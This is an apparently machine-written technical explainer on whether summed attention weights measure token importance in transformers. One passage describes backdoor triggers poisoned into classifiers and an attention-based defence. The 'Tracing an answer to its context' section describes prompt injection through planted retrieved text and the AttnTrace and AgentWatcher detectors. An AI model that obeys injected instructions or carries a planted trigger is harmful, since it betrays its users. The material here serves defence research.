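# Summing attention over layers and heads as a measure of token importance

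## How a transformer mixes information between positions

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence, usually a text, by repeatedly passing information between positions in a step called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced transformers for machine translation, and the design now underlies most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For every pair of positions, attention computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of information one position takes from the other.

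Attention weights are easy to extract and seem to show which words the model used, so researchers often add them up across all layers and heads to rank the words of an input by importance. This score is called summed attention. Its meaning depends on what information each position holds when another position attends to it, and that information changes from layer to layer.

### Tokens, positions and layers

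A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the research on attention weights examines BERT, a Google model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin et al., *BERT*, 2018). A token's position is its place in the sequence. If every word is one token, the phrase "the key to the cabinets", an example from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), has "key" at position 2 and "cabinets" at position 5. A model predicting whether the next verb is singular or plural should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets".

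At every position the model holds a vector called the hidden state, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The model makes the first hidden state at each position by adding a learned vector for the token to a vector for its position number, because attention alone carries no information about word order. BERT also adds a third vector that marks which of two input sentences the token belongs to. At this stage, the hidden state at position 2 contains information about "key" and its position but nothing about "cabinets".

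The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every hidden state. Each layer has an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network. The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and attention weights. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144 attention weights from any one position to another.

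### One attention step

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the hidden state at each position into three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value vector $v$. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how strongly $i$ reads from $j$. The value vector at $j$ is the content that $i$ then copies. Vaswani and colleagues define the computation as

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

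Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $z_i$ is the head's result at position $i$. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point the same way. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Without it, the softmax would tend to put nearly all the weight on one position, which makes training difficult.

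A head's attention weights at each reading position always add up to 1, so the head assigns all of that weight even when no position holds useful information.

Each head multiplies its result by one more matrix and adds the product to the hidden state. Textbook descriptions usually concatenate the heads' results first, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is the same as running the heads independently and summing their outputs. They also point out that a head does two separable things. Its query and key matrices determine the attention weights, which specify only how much the head reads from each position. Its value and output matrices determine what information it takes from those positions.

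### From one layer to the next

Write $h_i^{l}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The full update, in the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues give in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is

$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output summed over heads and $f_i^{l}$ is the feed-forward output, which the network computes from $h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}$. The first term is the residual connection: the old hidden state goes into the new one unchanged, and the layer only adds to it. Applied from the first layer to the last, the formula makes any hidden state equal to the input vector at that position plus everything that the layers have since added there.

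The feed-forward network applies the same weights to each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Neither does layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state and is left out of the formula. (The original transformer applied it after each addition, whereas modern models apply it before each step, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024.) In a standard transformer, one token can therefore affect the hidden state at another token's position only through attention.

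Some recent models change this design. The Kimi Team's Attention Residuals replace the plain residual sum with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a large model built that way. This changes how a position combines its own earlier outputs, but attention still moves information between positions. Hybrid models differ more from the standard design. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 keep full attention in only a minority of their layers, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Their other layers either read from a limited window of positions or use a linear operation that takes less compute. These linear layers also carry information between positions, but they produce no softmax weights to sum.

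### Why the second layer reads from blends

In layer 1, every hidden state that a head reads from is still an input vector. An attention weight from position 5 to position 2 is then a weight on the token "key", just as it appears. After that layer, the hidden state at position 2 is

$$h_2^{1}=h_2^{0}+\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_j \alpha_{2j}\,M h_j^{0}+f_2^{1},$$

with $M$ standing for a head's value and output matrices multiplied together. The inner sum runs over all the positions that position 2 can read from, so each of their tokens may have left something there.

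Layer 2 computes its value vectors from these sums. Suppose a head in layer 2 reads from position 2 with a weight of 0.6. It copies information from "key", along with whatever position 2 picked up from "the" and "cabinets" in layer 1. The weight doesn't measure how much of the copied information comes from each token.

A token can also affect a position indirectly. If position 2 attends to "cabinets" in layer 1, and position 1 attends to position 2 in layer 2, then "cabinets" affects position 1 even if the direct attention weight between them is close to zero. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) illustrates this with three tokens and two layers. The first token can reach the second-layer state at its own position by three routes, one through each position after layer 1. With $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, there are $n^{L-1}$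 routes from a given input token to a given position in the final layer. For a 58-token input to the smaller BERT, that is about $2.5\times10^{19}$ routes.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, objected on this basis that people who visualise attention usually label its inputs with single words, although attention connects mixtures of words. They questioned the fixed-identity assumption, which holds that the hidden state at a position represents that position's input token at every layer. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling later hidden states "embeddings" partly for the same reason, since they believe a hidden state often reserves space for information about other tokens.

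The architecture alone does not determine how strongly a position's hidden state blends information from different tokens. The residual connection carries forward both the position's own token and the additions from other tokens. The feed-forward step is non-linear, so its output for a blend of two tokens is not the sum of its outputs for each. Any split of a later hidden state into shares per token therefore depends on the choice of measure.

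### Reading in both directions and reading left to right

In BERT, each position can attend to all the others, earlier and later, at every layer. BERT also uses special tokens that don't represent words. Every input begins with a classification token, CLS. Tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive use the final hidden state at that position as a summary of the whole text. Because CLS doesn't represent a word in the review, all the information its position holds about the review comes through attention. A separator token, SEP, marks the boundary between two sentences.

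The third special token, MASK, is used in BERT's training. Devlin and colleagues trained the model to predict the original tokens at a random 15% of positions. The input at these positions was MASK 80% of the time, a random token 10% of the time, and the original token the remaining 10%. So in about 90% of cases, training pushed the final hidden state at a position towards a token that was missing from the input there and could be inferred only from other positions.

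The GPT models and most current chatbots process text from left to right. They generate one token at a time, so no position may draw on tokens that come after it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. "Cabinets" can therefore receive information from "key", but not the reverse. The state at position $i$ mixes information from at most $i$ tokens, so position 1 attends only to itself and only the last position can draw on the entire text. Training has a similar effect to BERT's, in that the model uses the final hidden state at each position to predict the next token, whatever token the position started with.

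### What attribution asks

Attribution gives each input token a score for how much it affected a particular output. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a token to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

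So an attribution needs checking against the model. It is faithful if it matches what the model's computation depends on, and merely plausible if it picks out the words a person would have picked. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, measures the two separately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet.

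The most direct way to measure a token's importance is to remove it and measure how the model's output changes. Abnar and Zuidema use a version called blank-out, which replaces each token in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and records the change in the predicted probability of the correct answer. For generated text, the change is usually measured in the log-probability of a token that the model produced, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). A sentence with a missing token may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change comes from the unusual input. Replacing the token instead of deleting it at least keeps the length the same.

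Input gradients score a token without removing it. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if the token's input vector moved slightly, and the length of the gradient vector is the token's score. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input vector. Both methods reflect only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so if the output has levelled off, the gradient can be near zero even for a token whose removal would change the answer.

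To test a whole ranking of tokens, DeYoung and colleagues define two further measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an attribution ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's confidence when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so a low score is good. If a model is 90% confident on the full input, 30% without the top tokens and 85% with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the supposedly important tokens. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens to avoid a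 single arbitrary cut-off.

Their results show that one method can be more plausible but less faithful than another. On film reviews, attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). LIME fits a simple model to the effects of many perturbed inputs. It scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. The attention in that test came from a single extra layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network, so the results may not hold for a transformer's own heads.

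Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers remove tokens in different ways. *Contribution Weights* (2026) removes a token by setting the value vectors at its position to zero in every layer. This removes the whole position, including any information it has gathered from other tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes another bias in tests of left-to-right models. Some tests remove information in proportion to the attribution scores, so the amount removed depends on how a method spreads its scores. The paper corrects for the expected amount of information lost before comparing methods.

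## What the summed attention score computes

Let $\alpha_{ij}^{l,h}$ be the attention weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. In its fullest form, summed attention adds up all the weights that go to position $j$:

$$S_j=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}^{l,h},$$

for a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and an input of $n$ tokens. Users of the score then treat $S_j$ as the importance of the input token at position $j$. That step needs the fixed-identity assumption, since only the layer-1 weights in the sum fall on the token itself.

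The score can compare tokens only within one input. Each head's weights at each reading position add up to 1, so the scores of all positions add up to $L\times H\times n$ for any text of $n$ tokens. For a 58-token input to the smaller BERT, the total is 8,352, an average of 144 per token. One token's score can rise only if others fall, and a text in which no word matters much has the same total as an equally long text in which several words do.

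Dividing by the number of heads makes the numbers easier to read and leaves the ranking as it was. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, average the attention weights of all layers and heads into one table, with a row for each reading position and a column for each position it reads from. For a three-token input, the table might be

$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&0.2\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.1&0.7&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

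The columns add up to 0.8, 1.6 and 0.6. Das and colleagues call these totals the tokens' "attention importance", and token 2 has the highest.

### Which reading positions count

The ranking depends on which positions' attention is summed. In the table, position 1 places half of its attention weight on itself, so a score that used only the first row would rank token 1 first.

Das and colleagues include every row because they are looking for tokens that attract attention from the whole input. They want to stop backdoor attacks, in which someone poisons a classifier's training data so that a rare string such as "cf" triggers a chosen label. They subtract the average importance (which is always 1) from each token's importance and multiply the result by the length of the token's input gradient, relative to the average gradient. If any token's product exceeds a threshold set on clean texts, the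 defence garbles that token before the model classifies the text. On BERT, this cut the success rate of three attacks to zero on all three datasets. In a further test on news articles, the combined score stopped more attacks than attention or gradients did alone. Planted triggers are easy to detect this way, though, because they dominate the attention of many heads whatever the surrounding text, as earlier work had found.

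A sum over all reading positions is also not specific to any particular output. A BERT classifier normally uses only the final hidden state at CLS, so attention from the other positions in the last layer can't affect the label. That attention still makes up about 8% of the sum over 12 layers.

The alternative is to count only attention from the position that produces the output. Both versions are common in image models, whose tokens are patches of a picture. *Adaptive Sparse ViT* (2022) lists attention received from other tokens and closeness to the class token, the counterpart of CLS, as popular ways to choose which patches a model can drop to save computation. The paper criticizes both for treating all heads equally, and instead weights each head by its estimated importance for each token.

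For generated text, the reading positions are usually those of the answer. *InfoMem* (2026) scores how useful a piece of context is for a known answer by feeding the context, question and answer to a small language model and averaging the attention weights across heads in the last layer only. This avoids adding weights from different layers, but the hidden states that the last layer reads have already passed through all the earlier layers, so the score still relies on the fixed-identity assumption.

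### Sums, maxima and learned weights

Scoring a whole passage requires a rule for combining its tokens, and *InfoMem* uses two. One adds up the attention that an answer token gives to all the tokens in the context, and the other keeps only the largest single weight. Both then average over the answer's tokens. The two rules can rank contexts differently. A context of 100 tokens with a weight of 0.005 each has a total of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.005, while a context with one token at 0.4 and zero elsewhere scores 0.4 on both. Totals favour long passages. Averaging over the passage's tokens removes that advantage but lowers the score of a long passage that contains one decisive sentence.

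Another choice is whether to combine the heads at all. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which looks for the important sentences in a model's written reasoning, keeps the heads separate. For each head, it averages the token weights into sentence-to-sentence weights and measures how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate on a few sentences. The paper only hypothesizes that these sentences matter most, since attention weights do not necessarily imply causal links.

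Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace the equal weighting of heads with a learned one. If $a_s^{l,h}$ is the attention that a head gives to passage $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, their score is

$$\tau_s=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,a_s^{l,h}.$$

Setting every $\theta_{lh}$ to the same value gives the ordinary sum, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call naive. In earlier tests, attention-based scores were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. To learn the coefficients, they remove random sets of passages from training examples, record how the probability of the model's answer changes, and fit the score to predict those changes. They can then score a new answer using only its attention weights.

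One of their examples shows why heads might deserve different weights. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, an American football report and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the model's answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. An unweighted sum gives all three heads the same weight.

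### Four studies from 2019

Brunner and colleagues say that four studies from 2019 make the fixed-identity assumption by summing attention to a position over layers or heads. Their description closely fits only one of these studies, and none of them claims that summed attention ranks words by their influence on a model's output.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the smaller BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. For each of the 144 heads separately, they averaged the attention to tokens such as CLS, SEP, full stops and commas. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to SEP. The two SEPs in a 128-token passage would together get only 1/64 of the attention if heads spread it evenly. If attention were summed over all layers and heads, those five layers alone would give each SEP in such a passage about 13 times the average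 token's score, although SEP is only a separator.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether attention follows grammar. For each head, they treated the word that received the most attention as a prediction of a grammatical relation. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word at a fixed distance. They then trained a classifier to predict whether one word grammatically governs another, using a weighted sum of all 144 heads' attention between the two words in both directions. A version that also used word vectors found the right governing word 77% of the time. This sum runs over layers, but it scores pairs of words with learned weights, and they use it to argue that attention contains information about syntax. When they call attention weights a measure of importance, they mean importance for a position's next hidden state,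 one layer at a time.

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues collected the 144 attention weights from one word to another into a list, which they call a model-wide attention vector, without adding them up. A linear classifier trained on these lists detected whether two words were grammatically related with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second classifier picked the right type of relation out of 30 in 71.9% of cases. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum in which each head can have a different weight, including a negative one, so these results don't support adding all heads with equal weight. Coenen and colleagues also draw no conclusion about which words matter.

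*Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to being about word importance. Baan and colleagues trained a model with an encoder that processes a news article and a decoder that writes the summary while attending to the encoder's hidden states. For each head, they added up the attention each article token received over all the steps of writing the summary, and displayed the totals as a heatmap. Some heads seemed to pick out places, people or organisations.

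To check that they hadn't just chosen favourable examples, Baan and colleagues grouped the totals by word class over about 1,000 articles. Named entities made up a tenth of the tokens in an average article but received 27% of the most specialised head's attention. A second model, identical except for its random starting values, developed different specialisations. Baan and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful about using attention as an explanation. They also concede that there is "no proof" that a hidden state corresponds to the input token at the same index. This problem affects their sums even though they never add across layers or heads, because the decoder attends to hidden states in which the encoder has already mixed information from different tokens.

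The remaining study does sum over every layer and head. Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, used BERT's attention to decide what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", the candidates for "it" are "trophy" and "suitcase". Let $A_c^{l,h}$ be the attention weight between the pronoun and candidate $c$ in one head, and let $M_c^{l,h}$ be 1 if $c$ has the largest weight of all the candidates in that head and 0 otherwise. Their Maximum Attention Score is

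$$\mathrm{MAS}(c)=\frac{\sum_{l,h}M_c^{l,h}A_c^{l,h}}{\sum_{c'}\sum_{l,h}M_{c'}^{l,h}A_{c'}^{l,h}}.$$

Each head counts only towards its top candidate, which can reverse the result of a plain sum. Suppose three heads give "trophy" weights of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.19, and "suitcase" weights of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.22. The plain sums are 0.67 for "trophy" and 0.52 for "suitcase". The mask leaves 0.30 for "trophy" and 0.42 for "suitcase", so "suitcase" wins with a score of 0.42/0.72, or 0.58.

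Without any training for the task, the method answered 68.3% of the questions correctly on PDP-60, which has 60 pronoun problems, and 60.3% on WSC-273, which has 273 harder ones. The best earlier results in Klein and Nabi's main comparisons were 66.7% and 57.1%. The lead is one question on PDP-60 and about one standard error on WSC-273. Klein and Nabi also mention a language model trained on specially selected text that had reached 62.6% on WSC-273. Later language models have far surpassed all of these scores. Still, guessing would get 50% on WSC-273, so the 2019 result is evidence that summed attention carries some information about reference. But the test compared the score with people's answers, and BERT produced no answers of its own that the score could explain.

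### Tracing an answer to its context

Recent security tools make the stronger claim. A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents can pick up text that an attacker has planted there. In a prompt injection, the planted text is an instruction, such as an order to ignore the user and write a positive review. In a knowledge corruption attack, it can simply be false information. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention to find the passages responsible after such an attack has succeeded. They start from the average weight that the tokens of the response $Y$ give to context token $j$:

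$$a_j=\frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in Y}\alpha_{ij}^{l,h}.$$

$a_j$ is described as a measure of the token's overall contribution to the response. The measure is slightly indirect, because a left-to-right model uses the position of each response token to predict the token after it. The average omits the last position of the prompt, which produces the first token of the response.

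The simplest score for a passage is the mean of $a_j$ over its tokens. Wang and colleagues found two problems with it. Most of the attention to a passage goes to a few tokens, so the mean consists largely of noise from the rest. Attention also spreads out when several passages push the model towards the same response. This follows from the softmax. If five tokens have identical keys, they receive identical weights, so none of them can get more than 0.2. Wang and colleagues prove a more general bound for keys that are only similar, and confirm by measurement that the largest weight on a planted token falls as the number of planted passages rises.

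The AttnTrace method therefore averages only the five highest values of $a_j$ in each passage. It also draws a random 40% of the passages, scores them without the others, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Each passage appears in about 12 rounds, usually with fewer competing passages than in the full context. Its final score is the average over the rounds.

The five top tokens are often punctuation marks such as full stops. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about a sentence there, which is possible in a left-to-right model because the full stop comes after the rest of the sentence. If they are right, the weight on a full stop would reflect the whole sentence. That would help AttnTrace score passages, but it would mislead a reader of a single-token ranking, where the full stop would appear most important. A passage score needs only the weaker assumption that the hidden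 states within a passage mostly carry information from that passage. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injections, similarly averages attention over heads, layers and output tokens. It finds the tokens with unusually high weights and keeps the text around them, because some tokens of a malicious instruction may have low weights themselves.

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace against several other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each method picked the five passages it ranked as most responsible for the response, and precision is the share of those that the attacker had planted. AT2 is the learned weighting of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. The single-passage test measures how probable the response is when the model is given one passage at a time, and TracLLM searches combinations of passages in a similar way.

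| Method | MuSiQue (injection) | NarrativeQA (injection) | QMSum (injection) | NQ (corruption) | HotpotQA (corruption) | MS-MARCO (corruption) | Seconds per response, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Single-passage test | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
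| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 8.1 |

On the three knowledge corruption datasets, 5 of about 50 passages were planted, so picking at random would give a precision of about 0.1. The plain average does far better, and the refinements close most of the remaining gap. Learned head weights helped against prompt injections but did worse than equal weights on knowledge corruption, perhaps because the useful heads differ between tasks. On prompt injections, attention has no clear advantage over the much simpler single-passage test, with the two within five points.

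RAGOrigin, a method designed for systems that retrieve documents, matched or beat AttnTrace on all six datasets and took about half the time. It did worse than AttnTrace when the attacker split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the context, with a precision of 0.33 on MuSiQue compared with AttnTrace's 0.78. RAGOrigin scores each passage independently, so it tends to miss pieces that only work together.

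Wang and colleagues also checked directly whether the passages AttnTrace picked mattered to the output, by removing them and running the model again. On MuSiQue, with three planted copies of an instruction, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 1%. This worked for closed models too. With GPT-5, the rate fell from 60% to zero. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues fed its responses to Llama and found the text that had influenced GPT-5 using only Llama's attention weights.

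## The assumption that a position still stands for its token

To get from a high summed score to an important token, one needs four premises:

1. The hidden state at position $j$ stands for token $j$ at every layer (the fixed-identity assumption).
2. An attention weight measures how much one position takes from another.
3. Weights from different heads and layers share one scale, so it makes sense to add them.
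4. All the credit for a weight belongs to the token at the position it falls on. None of it has to go back to the tokens that this position read from in earlier layers.

Premises 2 and 3 are about the size of each contribution and could fail even in a single-layer model. Premises 1 and 4 are about which token a contribution comes from. They hold automatically in layer 1 but may not hold from layer 2 onwards.

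If position 2 held only "key" at every layer, there would be nothing to pass back, and premise 4 would follow from premise 1. But people can also accept premise 1 in the looser sense that position 2 still holds "key" along with other information. In that case, premise 4 is false, even if "key" is still easy to identify there.

Brunner and colleagues object to summing attention over layers because "the given position might encode a different mixture of inputs in each layer". They start from the claim that researchers assume without justification that a position still stands for its token, not that the assumption is false. In their view, researchers also assume this when they train classifiers on hidden states to look for properties of a word without checking how much of the word is still there. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) raise the same doubt about studies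 of single heads, so they use attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) list "token identity persists across layers" among the assumptions behind attention heatmaps and report that it fails. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the original embedding at its position had dropped substantially. This drop doesn't prove that the token is lost, because a hidden state can point in a new direction and still contain the token in a form that later layers can use. Their other result is more troubling for users of heatmaps, which still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, so a sensible-looking heatmap is not evidence that positions have kept their tokens.

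### A two-layer example

Take a left-to-right model with two layers, one head per layer and no residual connection. Suppose that premises 2 and 3 hold, so a weight of 0.8 means that 80% of the new hidden state comes from that position. The input is three tokens, A, B and C, and the output depends only on the final state at position C. The weights in layer 1, with one row for each reading position, and C's weights in layer 2 are

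$$\text{layer 1: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.1&0.6&0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{layer 2, position C: }\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In layer 2, C takes 80% of its new state from position B. But position B is by then 80% A, so 0.64 of C's final state is content from A that came through B. Another 0.10 comes from position A directly, and 0.01 comes from what C itself read from A in layer 1. The same calculation for the other tokens gives the second row of this table:

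| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of C's weights in the two layers | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Share of C's final state, traced to the input | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The average puts A last, although A supplies three quarters of the state that determines the output.

Counting every reading position would rank A first here, but only by luck, because B's weight of 0.8 on A would enter the sum whether or not C read from B in layer 2. If C's weights in layer 2 were (0, 0, 1), its final state would be 10% A, 60% B and 30% C. All the layer-1 weights plus C's layer-2 weights would add up to 1.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.3 for C, which would rank B last even though it contributes the most.

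BERT shows a similar discrepancy. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) found that heads in the first layers attend mostly to earlier positions and heads in later layers mostly to later ones. But the later positions already contain information from earlier words, so this pattern does not mean that the upper layers draw mainly on later words. When Pascual and colleagues used gradients to trace each head's input back to the original tokens, the balance between earlier and later words was much more even, especially after layer 4.

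Tracing weights through the layers still misses some information. *InversionView* (2024) describes a first-layer head that attends to only one of two tens digits, yet its output also indicates that the other digit is roughly between 4 and 8. Where the head attends depends on both digits, so the lack of attention to one digit gives information about it. A method that only follows attention weights would give the unattended digit no credit.

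### Four senses of identity

The weakest version of the claim that a position keeps its identity is that its index stays the same, so position 5 is still position 5 after layer 10. This is true by definition and implies nothing about content. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, warn against treating a token and the hidden state with the same index as interchangeable. They point to earlier experiments in which changing a trained model's attention greatly reduced its accuracy, but training a new model with different attention did not. They infer that the new model had probably moved information to other positions.

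They also measured how widely the influence on a hidden state spreads over the input tokens, on a scale from 0 (one token has all the influence) to 1 (all tokens have equal influence). The average was 0.76 for a transformer that classifies film reviews. A hidden state can score this high even if its own token influences it far more than any other token does. For example, in a text of 201 tokens, a hidden state that gets 30% of its influence from its own token and the rest equally from the other 200 would score 0.81.

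Token identifiability is a stronger sense, in which a decoder can identify the input token from the hidden state at its position. Brunner and colleagues themselves doubt that this is enough to equate a hidden state with its input word. One problem is that several tokens can be recoverable from the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last position in left-to-right transformers with smooth components, so that one state almost surely determines the whole prompt.

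The proof treats the squared distance between the states produced by two prompts as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the parameters gives the two prompts different states. Random starting values have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero, and gradient descent doesn't move them there. In billions of comparisons across six language models, no two prompts produced the same state.

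In such a model, the state at position 50 depends only on the first 50 tokens, so it is also the last state of a 50-token prompt. By the theorem, its value after the final layer determines all 50 tokens. If a position stood for every token that could be recovered from its state, position 50 would stand for all 50 tokens.

A position might instead keep its identity in the sense that its own token contributes more to its hidden state than any other token does. Position B in the example fails this test after layer 1. But a token with only a 10% share passes if no other token has more than 9%, and summed attention would still credit it with all the attention to its position.

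In the strictest, causal sense, a position stands for its token if the output depends on the token through that position. Changing only what the hidden state at position 5 contains about token 5 would then change the output. A large contribution from the token to that hidden state doesn't guarantee this, because later layers may not use it.

Summed attention needs the causal sense, since a weight on position $j$ is evidence about token $j$ only if the output depends on token $j$ through that position. It also needs other tokens not to reach the output by the same route. Let $w_j^l$ be the weight that the output position gives to position $j$ in layer $l$, and let $s_{jk}^l$ be the fraction of what it reads there that comes from token $k$. The residual connection preserves what each layer adds. Leaving aside the feed-forward steps and the output position's own starting vector, token $k$ therefore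 deserves a credit of

$$\sum_l\sum_j w_j^l\,s_{jk}^l,$$

whereas summed attention gives it $\sum_l w_k^l$. The two agree for every possible set of weights only if $s_{kk}^l=1$, which means that each position contains nothing but its own token.

Summed attention can rank tokens correctly even when positions no longer hold only their own tokens. If every position's own token has the same share $s$ in every layer, the other $n-1$ tokens share the rest equally, and $s$ is above $1/n$, a token's true credit rises steadily with the attention its position receives. The summed score then exaggerates the differences between tokens but puts them in the right order. Real models don't mix tokens this evenly. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found nouns and verbs keep larger shares of their positions than prepositions and determiners do.

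### Special tokens, split words and full stops

Every BERT input starts with the CLS token, so the token at position 1 is trivial to recover. But everything that position later holds about the text comes from other tokens, so attention to it should be credited to those tokens.

Brunner and colleagues found that CLS gathers most of its context from around the SEP between two paired sentences, and that the tokens directly before and after that SEP contribute the most. They suggest that this comes from BERT's training to predict whether the second sentence follows the first. Leaving CLS out of a word ranking discards its score instead of reassigning it to the words that contributed to CLS.

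SEP raises the same problem. According to Pascual and colleagues, BERT stores general context at the SEP positions, so a head that attends to this separator may be collecting information from the whole input. Their gradient shares always add up to 1, so they measure each input token's relative contribution to what the head reads, but not the size of what it reads.

At a masked position, the input token is a placeholder and training pushes the hidden state towards a different word. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured this shift in a masked model they trained. They sorted hidden states into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information the clusters carry about the input word and about the word to predict. At positions where a random word had replaced the original, information about the input word fell with depth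 and information about the original rose. They also found that a left-to-right model lost information about the current word and gained information about the next.

The test used random replacements, but the same should hold for MASK, which has no content of its own to preserve. In "Mary convinced John of MASK love", an example from Abnar and Zuidema, a head in the last layers that attends to the masked position probably picks up information close to "his" or "her", but summed attention counts this as attention to the MASK token.

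Split words show the same shift on a smaller scale. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the token at a position, and its neighbours, from the hidden state there. At the last piece of a word or name, but not at other positions, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that piece and for the pieces before it. They suspect that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole word. Such overwriting is compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which guarantees only that some difference between prompts remains, however small or hard to extract.

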